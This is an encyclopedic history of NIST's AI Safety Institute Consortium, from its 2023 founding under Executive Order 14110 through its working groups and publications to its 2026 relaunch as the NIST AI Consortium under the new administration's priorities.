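# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), now the NIST AI Consortium

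## How NIST formed the consortium and who joined, 2023 to early 2024

The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium is a group of companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies that work with US government scientists on ways to measure and test artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards, runs it. NIST founded the group in November 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) and announced its first members in February 2024. Its original purpose was to support the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a NIST unit that the Commerce Department had announced a day before the consortium. On 29 May 2026, NIST gave the consortium its present name, widened its scope and called for new members.

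### NIST, the executive order and the new institute

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because, as NIST (2009) recounts, American measurement infrastructure lagged behind that of the United Kingdom and Germany. *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on the website StandardsPortal.org, describes NIST as the national institute for metrology, the science of measurement, which also coordinates the government's work on technical standards with that of the private sector. NIST is not a regulator, and IEEE's *NIST*, a short reference article, explains that it does not make standards mandatory. Its guidance therefore has an effect only where people choose to adopt it, which partly explains why NIST likes to write guidance with others. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*, given when the consortium launched, Laurie Locascio, then the agency's director, credited an open and inclusive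 process with increasing "buy-in" for the result.

Locascio's example was the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, at the direction of Congress, after 18 months of drafting during which it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework's core is four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the risks in their context), measure (assess them) and manage (act on them). Measuring was the difficult function, because advice to measure a risk is of limited use where no reliable measurement exists. NIST acknowledged in a roadmap published with the framework that methods for evaluating AI systems needed to improve.

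On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set a deadline for part of that work. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines. Section 4.1(a) called for a companion to the AI RMF on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and another to NIST's framework for secure software development. It also called for benchmarks for harmful capabilities, testing environments, and guidelines on red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it as an adversary would).

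Much of the section concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Section 4.2 gave NIST's guidance some legal weight by requiring developers of these models to report their results in red-team tests based on it.

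The Commerce Department announced US AISI on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly evaluating the most advanced models, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, was at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that day and told academics and company representatives in the audience to expect a call. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," she said, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*.

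The next day, NIST (2023) invited participants to join the consortium, which it described as "a core element" of the institute. US AISI itself planned to build a government team that could test frontier models directly, according to slides published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). The consortium let outsiders help develop the methods and guidance.

### The notice of 2 November 2023

NIST set out the terms in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The stated aim was "a new measurement science" that would identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" for developing and using AI safely. To do this, NIST proposed giving members a place to share information, running joint research projects, and evaluating test systems and prototypes.

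The notice listed seventeen fields of expertise, and applicants needed expertise in only one. The list ranged from technical fields such as red-teaming, AI metrology and model interpretability to psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities), economic analysis, workforce skills and "socio-technical" methods, which treat a system together with the people around it. Members could also contribute models, data or products, infrastructure for projects, or space for visiting researchers and workshops.

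NIST gave the consortium nine tasks. Most of them follow the executive order closely:

| Subject | Task in the notice | Counterpart in section 4.1(a) of EO 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1. Guidelines, tools, methods and best practices to help industry standards develop | Guidelines and best practices |
| Capability benchmarks | 2. Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm | Benchmarks for evaluating and auditing capabilities |
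| Secure development | 3. Secure-development practices for generative AI, with special attention to dual-use foundation models | Companion to the secure software framework |
| Test environments | 4. Testing environments, and their availability | Testbeds |
| Red-teaming | 5. Methods and skills for red-teaming and for machine learning that preserves privacy | Red-teaming guidelines |
| Content authentication | 6. Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content | None here; another part of the order covers it |
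| Workforce skills | 7. Criteria for the skills that AI work requires, including risk management and testing | None |
| People and AI | 8. Research on how people make sense of AI and use it in different settings | None |
| Chains of responsibility | 9. Guidance on how the organisations involved in an AI system's life depend on one another | None |

The last three tasks reflect an older interest of NIST's. In the AI RMF, NIST had already treated AI systems as socio-technical, shaped by human behaviour as well as by code and data. These three tasks are also the vaguest of the nine. A benchmark or a testbed is a definite product, while work to "explore the complexities" of society and technology, in the notice's words, has no clear endpoint. None of the nine tasks involved certifying a member's product or approving a model for release.

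### How an organisation joined

Applicants first sent NIST a letter of interest by web form, email or post. The letter had to name the organisation's intended role, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use in the work. Letters could not include proprietary information, and NIST warned that it would not treat anything in them as confidential.

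NIST then selected participants from the applicants who had submitted complete letters, on a "first come, first served" basis. The notice contained no scoring scheme, so speed counted for more than merit, although NIST could decline an applicant. NIST also did not promise to use everything that members offered.

In its press release, NIST asked for letters by 2 December 2023, but in the notice it offered to accept them on an ongoing basis and to begin work no earlier than 4 December. The window stayed open until 15 January 2024. By then NIST had received over 600 letters, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, put the number of successful applicants at 200, so about two-thirds of applicants were not in the first group.

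A selected organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* sets out the terms. The laboratory and its partner may both contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not give money to a non-federal partner. Contributions go toward specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. A CRADA is not a procurement contract, so NIST was not hiring the consortium's members.

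Under the statute, a partner can keep title to an invention that its own employee makes alone, normally in exchange for giving the government a free and irrevocable licence to use it. If a laboratory employee helped make the invention, the laboratory may license or assign the patent to the partner. NIST must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from a partner, and it may withhold similarly sensitive results of the joint research, usually for up to five years.

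These protections are in slight tension with the notice, in which NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The consortium could satisfy both by publishing a guideline without the company data behind it, but readers then couldn't tell which member had supplied what.

NIST could choose to make a separate agreement with organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA. The notice gave no examples of such organisations, and the statute allows CRADAs with a wide range of partners, including companies, universities, foundations, state and local governments and other federal agencies.

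Membership also cost $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, though the notice mentions no fee. Even if every organisation on the first list had paid, the fees would have totalled less than $230,000 a year, against an annual NIST budget that VentureBeat put at just over $1.6 billion. NIST stood to gain mainly people, data and expertise. It had reason to want them, because at the launch it was unclear whether US AISI would get the $10 million that a bipartisan group of senators had requested to help set it up. Rumman Chowdhury, a former head of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told VentureBeat that the executive order had given the institute "an unfunded mandate". NIST wrote in the notice that it hoped to use members' resources to meet the order's requirements.

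### The first members

Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, one day after naming Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, as its chief technology officer (NIST, 2024). Work may have begun slightly earlier, since NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, written in July 2026, date its start to January. The schedule was tight either way, because 101 of the executive order's 270 days had passed by the day of the announcement.

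The official figure was "more than 200" members. The list NIST published has 225 entries, or 224 without a duplicate entry for Humane Intelligence. The total would be slightly lower if each university counted as one member, because the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two institutes on the list.

Most of the best-known American AI developers joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as did the Canadian company Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI does not appear on the member list. The chip designers NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also joined, as did Amazon, IBM and Databricks, which sell cloud computing and data services.

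But only a small minority of members were companies that train large models, and far more used AI, sold services around it or studied it. The banks included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, and the defence contractors included Northrop Grumman, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. The large accountancy firms joined, as did Pfizer, Kaiser Permanente, BP, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. The universities included Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Johns Hopkins and several groups at Stanford.

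A smaller set of members worked on AI safety in the narrower sense of preventing severe harm from advanced systems. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Redwood Research, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety do technical research, and SecureBio works on biological threats. Civil-rights and labour organisations also joined, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino advocacy group UnidosUS, the education fund of the Leadership Conference (a civil-rights coalition) and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the largest American federation of trade unions.

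The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* called the membership "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". That description fits METR or the benchmarking group MLCommons, but the list also includes law firms, trade associations and the New York Public Library, and the Department did not give a count of these teams. The release also mentioned state and local governments, but the list has no city or county government. It has two state agencies, from California and Kansas, and one federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

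Some members explained why they had joined in statements that MeriTalk printed. Jason Oxman, president of the Information Technology Industry Council, said the trade association expected the consortium to advance both standards and innovation. Gaurav Pal, chief executive of the security company stackArmor, wanted to help federal agencies adopt AI faster and more safely. Both statements were publicity, but they show that some members joined the safety consortium largely to promote AI adoption.

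NIST marked five organisations as provisional members: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. The list does not explain the term and may have been incomplete. A research group at the University of Illinois said it had joined as a provisional member on 8 February, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group announces participation in Department of Commerce consortium*, but the university is not on the list.

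Membership kept growing after the launch. Tabassi said on 11 June 2024 that the consortium had more than 280 members and five working groups. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) reported more than 290 members that December. The new members probably came from the original 600 or so applicants, since NIST had stopped taking new letters but still considered those it held. If so, a little under half of the applicants had become members by the end of the year. NIST expected to open a new round of applications in 2025.

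## The five working groups and what they produced in 2024

In 2024 NIST organised the consortium's work into five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The public record of these groups consists mainly of their names, a few remarks by members and NIST's short summary of a meeting in December 2024. NIST also published several substantial documents on the same subjects around that time, but they contain little evidence that the consortium produced them, and there is good evidence that another group did much of the work on the most important one.

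### From four groups to five

NIST first proposed working groups at a workshop in November 2023, while organisations were still applying to join the consortium. The workshop slides, *A USAISI Workshop*, list only four: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and "Society and Technology". Red-teaming was then a topic within the evaluation group.

By the launch in February 2024, red-teaming had become a separate subject and NIST had added safety and security. Society and Technology, which would have dealt with standards and with putting the AI RMF into practice, had disappeared. NIST does not seem to have explained the change, but the new list was closer to the executive order. In its launch announcement, NIST presented the five subjects as contributions to the order's "priority actions". Tabassi told an audience in June 2024 that the groups would "sustain, scale, and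 implement" elements of the order. By subject, they match it roughly as follows:

| Working group | Closest task in the executive order |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk management for generative AI | A companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, section 4.1(a)(i)(A) |
| 2. Synthetic content | A report and guidance on authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content, section 4.5 |
| 3. Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, section 4.1(a)(i)(C), and test environments, section 4.1(a)(ii)(B) |
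| 4. Red-teaming | Guidelines for red-teaming, section 4.1(a)(ii) |
| 5. Safety and security | Guidelines for managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models, section 4.1(a)(ii)(A) |

At the workshop, NIST offered four of its biotechnology consortia as models. One of them, Genome in a Bottle, produces authoritative descriptions of particular human genomes for laboratories to use as benchmarks. The AI groups had no such obvious product. NIST promised guidelines, methods, best practices, benchmarks and test environments, most of which would be documents. Authorship is therefore important, because it is hard to credit a document to any one organisation when several hundred may have discussed it.

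### What the groups worked on

The group on **risk management for generative AI** addressed a gap in the AI RMF, which covers every kind of AI and so is too general to help much with the failings of systems that generate text or images. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient records, for example, needs to know what to do when a summary contains invented facts. This group is the best documented of the five, though the documentation is still sparse. One member described helping to draft NIST's guidance on the subject, and members later presented a reporting template based on that guidance.

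The **synthetic content** group dealt with text, images, audio and video that AI has made or altered. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) connected such material with fraud, disinformation and sexual images of real people. The two main technical responses are recording where content came from and examining it for signs that AI produced it. The public record does not show which of these the group worked on. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body that supports open-source AI, called the group "Synthetic Data", probably by mistake, since that phrase usually means artificial data for training models. LF AI & Data had people in all five groups and expected "planned deliverables" from them, but White and colleagues did not describe any.

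**Capability evaluations** test what a model can do, particularly where the ability could cause harm. *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing*, a NIST web page on the agency's assignments under the order, argued that testing had to go beyond performance and accuracy to cover risks to people and society. NIST promised benchmarks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, test environments built with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and open challenges in which outside teams could try their methods.

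NIST did begin some of this. Tabassi's timeline lists a generative AI challenge in April 2024 and the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in May, but does not connect either to the consortium's evaluation group. NIST said on the web page about its assignments that the work of a different body, the Generative AI Public Working Group, supported the task.

**Red-teaming** had become common among AI developers, but they had no agreed method. Two teams could attack the same model with different skills, time and access, which made their reports difficult to compare. *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI*, a March 2024 white paper from Carnegie Mellon University, a consortium member, described the consortium's subcommittees as responsible for helping NIST write guidelines on the practice. The paper is evidence of what a member expected the groups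 to do, not of what they did.

Tabassi listed red-teaming guidelines among the items the order required from NIST. The nearest published equivalent is AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). US AISI cited the order's red-teaming clause as part of the basis for these draft guidelines, which cover far more than red-teaming.

The **safety and security** group probably had the broadest subject, which includes AI 800-1 and NIST's guidance on secure software development for generative AI. In an overview of its work under the order, NIST (2024) explained that an attacker can compromise a generative system by putting malicious material in its training data, a risk that ordinary software guidance does not cover.

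NIST divided at least this group into smaller task forces. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a public comment by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on the draft of the same title (AI 800-1), includes a short biography that lists Jonas Schuett as a member of Working Group 5, Task Force 5.1. The biography does not give the task force's subject. Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford non-profit that had joined the consortium.

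### The first plenary meeting, December 2024

The members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland, where they reviewed the year and discussed research priorities for 2025. NIST reported that members had worked with scientists from US AISI and from NIST's AI Innovation Lab, the unit behind the AI RMF's generative AI companion. It also described three pieces of work that members presented, but it did not name the presenters or their working groups, so one can only guess from the subject which group did each.

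One presentation covered a voluntary reporting template for NIST's Generative AI Profile, which the order required as a companion to the AI RMF. The profile is a long list of risks and suggested actions. A company that follows it can describe its efforts however it likes, or not disclose them. With a template, companies would report under common headings, so customers and researchers could compare their reports. NIST mentioned "key findings" on how organisations could share risk management data and analysis in this way, which suggests that members had researched or tested the idea. NIST did not describe the template's contents or report that any company had completed one.

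Another presentation was about how to test whether foundation models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Members offered conclusions in three areas:

- **Capability assessment** is the measurement of what a model can do in the relevant sciences.
- **Threat modelling** is the attempt to work out who might cause harm, what resources they would have and where a model would make a difference to them.
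- **Evaluation methodology** is the design of the tests, including whether their results would hold in realistic conditions.

These areas depend on one another. A capability score means little without a threat model, because an AI model might answer difficult biology questions well and still add little danger if an attacker's main obstacle is laboratory skill. In AI 800-1, published the following month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. It added that inexpensive early tests can suggest a danger that more rigorous ones do not confirm. Rigorous tests are difficult to run, however, because few people have the necessary expertise, some of the information is closely guarded, and imitating an attacker very realistically could itself be dangerous or unethical.

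Members also presented an assessment of safeguards for models that companies offer as a service. Users send requests to the provider's computers and do not receive a copy of the model, so the provider can screen requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Most of this becomes impossible once people can download the model and run it themselves. NIST said only that the members had assessed "challenges and next steps" in preventing intentional misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described one such challenge in AI 800-1, where it said that safeguards are often "brittle" and that developers have few ways to find out whether they would be adequate in real use.

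NIST does not appear to have published any of the three. Caution has an obvious justification for the chemical and biological work, because a detailed account of dangerous abilities could help people who want to cause harm. A list of weaknesses in safeguards poses a similar but smaller risk. It is harder to see why NIST would hold back the reporting template, which companies cannot use if they cannot get it. The simplest explanation may be that members had not finished. NIST described the work as "findings", "takeaways" and "next steps", which fit interim results better than final ones.

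In July 2026 NIST announced that it was restarting a Chemical and Biological Security Task Group from the consortium's "previous incarnation". This group was not one of the five working groups of 2024, so it was probably one of the task forces within them.

### Who wrote NIST's main documents

When NIST announced the consortium in November 2023, it called the consortium and US AISI "central" to carrying out the order's assignments. Of the publications on those assignments, AI 600-1, AI 100-4 and AI 800-1 overlap most with the working groups. If the consortium was central to writing them, one would expect NIST to have credited it in them.

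NIST released AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, in July 2024. The profile defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including easier access to information about weapons, "confabulation" (false content that a system presents with confidence), leaks of personal data, harmful bias and damage to the environment. Most of the remaining pages contain suggested actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing these risks.

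NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biological threats, it cited research in which the language models of the time gave people minimal help beyond what they could get from a search engine. It still recommended continued monitoring and noted that specialised design tools for biology and chemistry might add abilities that language models lacked.

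In the acknowledgements, NIST thanked its Generative AI Public Working Group by name, along with eight staff members and guest researchers. The consortium appears there only in a background paragraph on NIST's AI work. The public working group was a separate body that NIST set up in June 2023, five months before it announced the consortium. Anyone interested could apply by filling in a form, and NIST's call for volunteers offered a chance to help develop a generative AI profile. NIST later said the group's "focused work" on that profile supported the order's task.

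The public working group's influence also shows in the profile's text. The group concentrated on governance, content provenance (records of where content came from), testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents, and NIST explained that the profile's suggested actions primarily address these four topics. The group's contribution to the profile is therefore much better documented than the consortium's.

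There is one piece of contrary evidence, from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies. In its June 2024 comments on the draft, SIIA (2024) wrote that, as a member of the consortium, it was "pleased to participate in the development of that product". There is no particular reason to doubt this first-hand statement.

The two accounts are compatible. NIST published the draft in April, about two months after the consortium's launch, and most of the structure must have existed by then. Members of the consortium's first working group could still have discussed the draft or proposed changes. SIIA did not describe what it contributed through the consortium, and it made its detailed criticisms in a public comment, which non-members could also submit.

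At least one of those criticisms may have had an effect. SIIA objected that the draft presented its twelve risks separately from the "trustworthy AI characteristics" in the AI RMF, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and asked NIST to connect them. The final version links each risk to the relevant characteristics. Others may have asked for the same thing, so this does not prove that SIIA caused the change. But readers can at least compare a public comment with the next version of a document, which they cannot do with a discussion inside a working group.

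AI 100-4, the synthetic content report, followed in November 2024. It surveys existing techniques rather than setting rules. Much of it concerns provenance, which a publisher can record in a digital watermark (information hidden in the content) or in metadata attached to the file. It also covers automated detection, ways to test all these techniques, and measures to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. NIST concluded that no single technique was a complete solution and that most might be years from wide use on mobile devices. It also warned that a genuine, correctly labelled image can still mislead people out of context.

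For this report, NIST thanked "the community" and ten named staff and guest researchers, and referred to consultations and responses to a public request for information. That community included consortium members and everyone else who wrote in, and NIST did not single out the synthetic content group in the acknowledgements.

US AISI wrote AI 800-1, releasing a first draft for comment in 2024 and a second in January 2025. The voluntary guidelines cover deliberate misuse of powerful models, for example to develop weapons, attack computer systems or create abusive images. They set seven objectives for developers: identify the potential risks, plan how to manage them, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they have done. The second draft has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber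 misuse. Its title page names only the institute, and its introduction does not mention the consortium.

The chemical and biological appendix came out a month after members presented their work on the same subject, so that work may have had some influence on it. But the institute also sought advice from the public in October 2024 through a request for information, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*. Without the members' presentation, one cannot tell which ideas came from which source.

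Members' actions suggest that they had little part in the first draft of AI 800-1. After commenting on it in September 2024, Abbate and Lekas, who write for SIIA, urged the institute to let members "develop, red-team, and fine tune the draft" in "the appropriate AISI Consortium task force". SIIA would have had less reason to ask if a task force had already reviewed the text in detail. Other members also gave their views through public comments. CDT and Data & Society (2024), two non-profits that work on technology's effects on society, called themselves "active members" of the consortium in a comment asking for more attention to the social and economic context of misuse. Schuett and colleagues also submitted public recommendations, although Schuett belonged to a consortium task force.

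The second draft addresses several of these points. Abbate and Lekas had wanted guidance for companies other than the original developer, and an approach based on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute included a section on the roles of cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and others, and stated that the guidelines apply to marginal risk. Consortium members may therefore have influenced AI 800-1 substantially, but the visible part of that influence went through a process open to everyone.

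### The missing records

When NIST relaunched the consortium in May 2026, the federal technology news outlet FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that it had been "unclear what the organization has been doing" since its creation. The outlet said NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

FedScoop's criticism is largely right on the substance, but it goes too far on goals. The 2023 founding notice listed nine tasks, and NIST published the subjects of the five working groups. It is also not quite true that NIST shared nothing about meetings or accomplishments, since its plenary summary covers both. But that summary describes the year's results in three bullet points, without a conclusion that another researcher could check or a method that a company could adopt.

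This falls well short of the "open and transparent" work that NIST had promised in the notice. At the workshop two weeks later, NIST promised in its slides to be open and transparent only "where possible". Some limits were legitimate, because members could share confidential business information under their research agreements and some of the work on weapons and safeguards was sensitive. Neither reason would have prevented NIST from publishing meeting dates, a list of task forces or a blank reporting template. NIST left the unqualified promise on the consortium's questions page when it updated the page in June 2025, six months after the plenary.

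## The change of government and the new mandate, January 2025 to May 2026

By January 2025 the consortium had been running for about a year, and its working groups followed an executive order that the incoming president had promised to repeal. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party had called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation, according to The National. Over the next sixteen months the consortium lost that order, the institute it was meant to support, and its name. NIST kept the members' research agreements and the central aim of developing a new measurement science.

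### The executive orders of January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed its replacement, *Executive Order 14179—Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening section calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for policies that would secure the country's position as the global leader in AI. According to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Trump also told senior advisers to write an AI action plan and to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

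That review would presumably have covered the consortium, since NIST's founding notice had described it as "in service of" the order's priorities. But the consortium's legal basis was in statutes, which a president cannot repeal. The notice cited four sections of the U.S. Code as NIST's authority, including the law on CRADAs and a provision on AI standards from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The revocation therefore took away most of the consortium's assignments but left NIST free to give it new ones.

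### Staff cuts and the end of US AISI

The people who had launched the consortium were also leaving. Locascio stepped down as NIST's director at the start of 2025 to head the American National Standards Institute, a private body, and Kelly announced her departure from US AISI in early February. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) cites Axios and Bloomberg reports of 19 February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would fall on probationary staff, who are typically in their first year at an agency. US AISI was so new that most of its staff were probationary, and Meyer thought the cuts might be "fatal" to it.

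Several advocacy groups objected. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a consortium member, said eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued that the savings would be trivial and that the government would lose its ability to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear or biological risks.

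These reactions were to a reported plan, which does not show how many people NIST dismissed. The worst prediction, that the institute would disappear, was wrong. Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards. In June 2025 he re-established US AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a later addition to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

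CAISI kept much of the institute's work on severe risks. The taskforce that tests models for dangers to national security had grown to more than ten federal agencies by May 2026. But CAISI's stated priorities were different. In slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was the spread of AI through the American economy, and the others included foreign adoption of American AI and competition with China.

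The effect of the new government's priorities on NIST's outside partners in 2025 is less clear. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against "ideological bias" had "begun to reach government scientists and their public partners" by April, and that this raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape the way NIST studies AI. "Public partners" could include consortium members, but NIST has many other collaborators.

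On its questions page, updated on 5 June 2025, NIST still described the consortium's goal as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI" and said that the work would put the AI RMF into practice. NIST also kept the consortium's old name on the page, and that name remained in use for almost a year after the institute ceased to exist.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration gave the consortium a new assignment on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies, and over 25 of them name NIST. The recommendation on the consortium is in a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem". That section treats rigorous testing as a way to measure AI's reliability and its performance in regulated industries, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

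The plan recommended convening "the NIST AI Consortium", ten months before NIST adopted that name. In the wording NIST quoted in its slides, the consortium would establish a new measurement science to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics to promote the development of AI". Most of that wording comes from NIST's 2023 notice, which went on to mention the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". Whoever drafted the recommendation seems to have started from NIST's text and cut the part about safety.

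The plan still recommended evaluating AI's risks to national security, and *2025 AI Action Plan*, its entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, also lists biosecurity and interpretability among its subjects. But the plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. The administration was thus willing to fund tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but was much less interested in several social harms that NIST had previously treated as AI risks.

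### The long wait for new applications

NIST did not reopen applications in 2025, although it had expected to. According to its questions page in June 2025, NIST was "not presently open to new letters of interest", and the same text was online that November.

NIST showed signs of preparing to reopen applications over the winter. It created the web page where it now takes letters of interest on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 it told its advisory committee about a "re-envisioned" consortium, under the heading "Looking Ahead". Applications reopened on 29 May 2026, more than 28 months after they closed in January 2024.

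NIST does not seem to have explained the delay. Waiting for the new administration's policy would have been a sensible reason until the Action Plan came out in July 2025, but not for the ten months after that.

The consortium did some work in this period. *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance US Manufacturing Productivity*, by the law firm King & Spalding, mentions a consortium workshop on "Tool Use in Agent Systems" and an August 2025 update by NIST on the lessons learned. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software, such as a search engine or a calendar. NIST's March 2026 slides also mention a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools, which is probably the same one.

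The slides also show that the members' agreements still had a practical use. NIST counted "290+ organizations via the AI Consortium CRADA" among CAISI's partnerships and listed them with METR, RAND and other organisations under agreements that could give CAISI access to private benchmarks and to company data on how AI is spreading. The slides do not show how many members had supplied anything.

One workshop and a set of contracts are still not much for a consortium of that size. In July 2026, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" the following month, in effect admitting that they had slowed or stopped.

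### The notices of 2023 and 2026

NIST set out the new mandate in a second Federal Register notice, published on 29 May 2026. In its summary, NIST (2026) reused much of the first notice's language, which makes the changes easy to find:

| | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the measurement science | "to promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | "to promote the development and use of AI" |
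| Systems of special interest | The most advanced, such as the most capable foundation models | None named in the summary |
| Policies and laws behind the work | Executive Order 14110, the AI RMF and its roadmap | The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan |
| Work named | Nine tasks, including capability benchmarks, red-teaming, content authentication and research on society and technology | Areas of application and research, including chemistry and biology, healthcare, energy, cybersecurity and evaluation methods |
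| Who may join | Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models | The same |
| Contract | A CRADA, or another agreement for bodies that cannot legally sign one | The same |

The phrase "safe and trustworthy" appears three times in the 2023 notice's summary but not in the 2026 notice's, where "safety" appears only in the consortium's former name. NIST also described the consortium's past differently, writing that AISIC had brought organisations together to develop guidelines and standards for AI measurement, "laying a foundation for global AI metrology". It did not mention in this account that safety had been the reason for founding the consortium.

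The legal basis changed less than it appears to in the table. NIST now cites the 2020 Act, which is the source of one of the statutes it listed as its authority in 2023. The political basis is new, and NIST slightly overstated it. NIST wrote that the Action Plan "mandated" its use of the consortium, but in its slides it had called the plan's contents "recommended Federal policy actions".

The kinds of work changed substantially. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a short guide to the notice, lists thirteen focus areas, several of which continue earlier work. Authenticating digital content was one of the nine original tasks, privacy and evaluation methods were parts of other tasks, and AISIC members had already studied chemical and biological misuse.

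Most of the new areas correspond to recommendations in the Action Plan. The plan recommended standards projects in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, and all three are on the list. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, another of the new areas. It recommended that NIST consider a forensic benchmark for detecting deepfakes, which fits the new area of law enforcement and forensic science. In 2023, NIST had similarly taken most of the consortium's tasks from Biden's executive order. The consortium's agenda has therefore depended heavily on what the sitting president wanted from NIST.

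According to PolicyRisk, NIST may also set up separate groups for research related to national security, choose their participants at its sole discretion and impose extra security requirements. NIST put off setting rules for classified work until after the relaunch. The 2023 notice had no similar provisions.

The expertise that NIST seeks from applicants has narrowed. As of October 2026, its application page listed eleven fields, compared with seventeen in the 2023 notice. NIST had removed these seven:

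- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- red-teaming
- human-AI teaming and interaction
- socio-technical methods

It had added one, security vulnerabilities. The page uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because Trump had signed an order in September replacing "artificial intelligence" with it, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The new term doesn't mean that the consortium had started to study machines far more capable than people.

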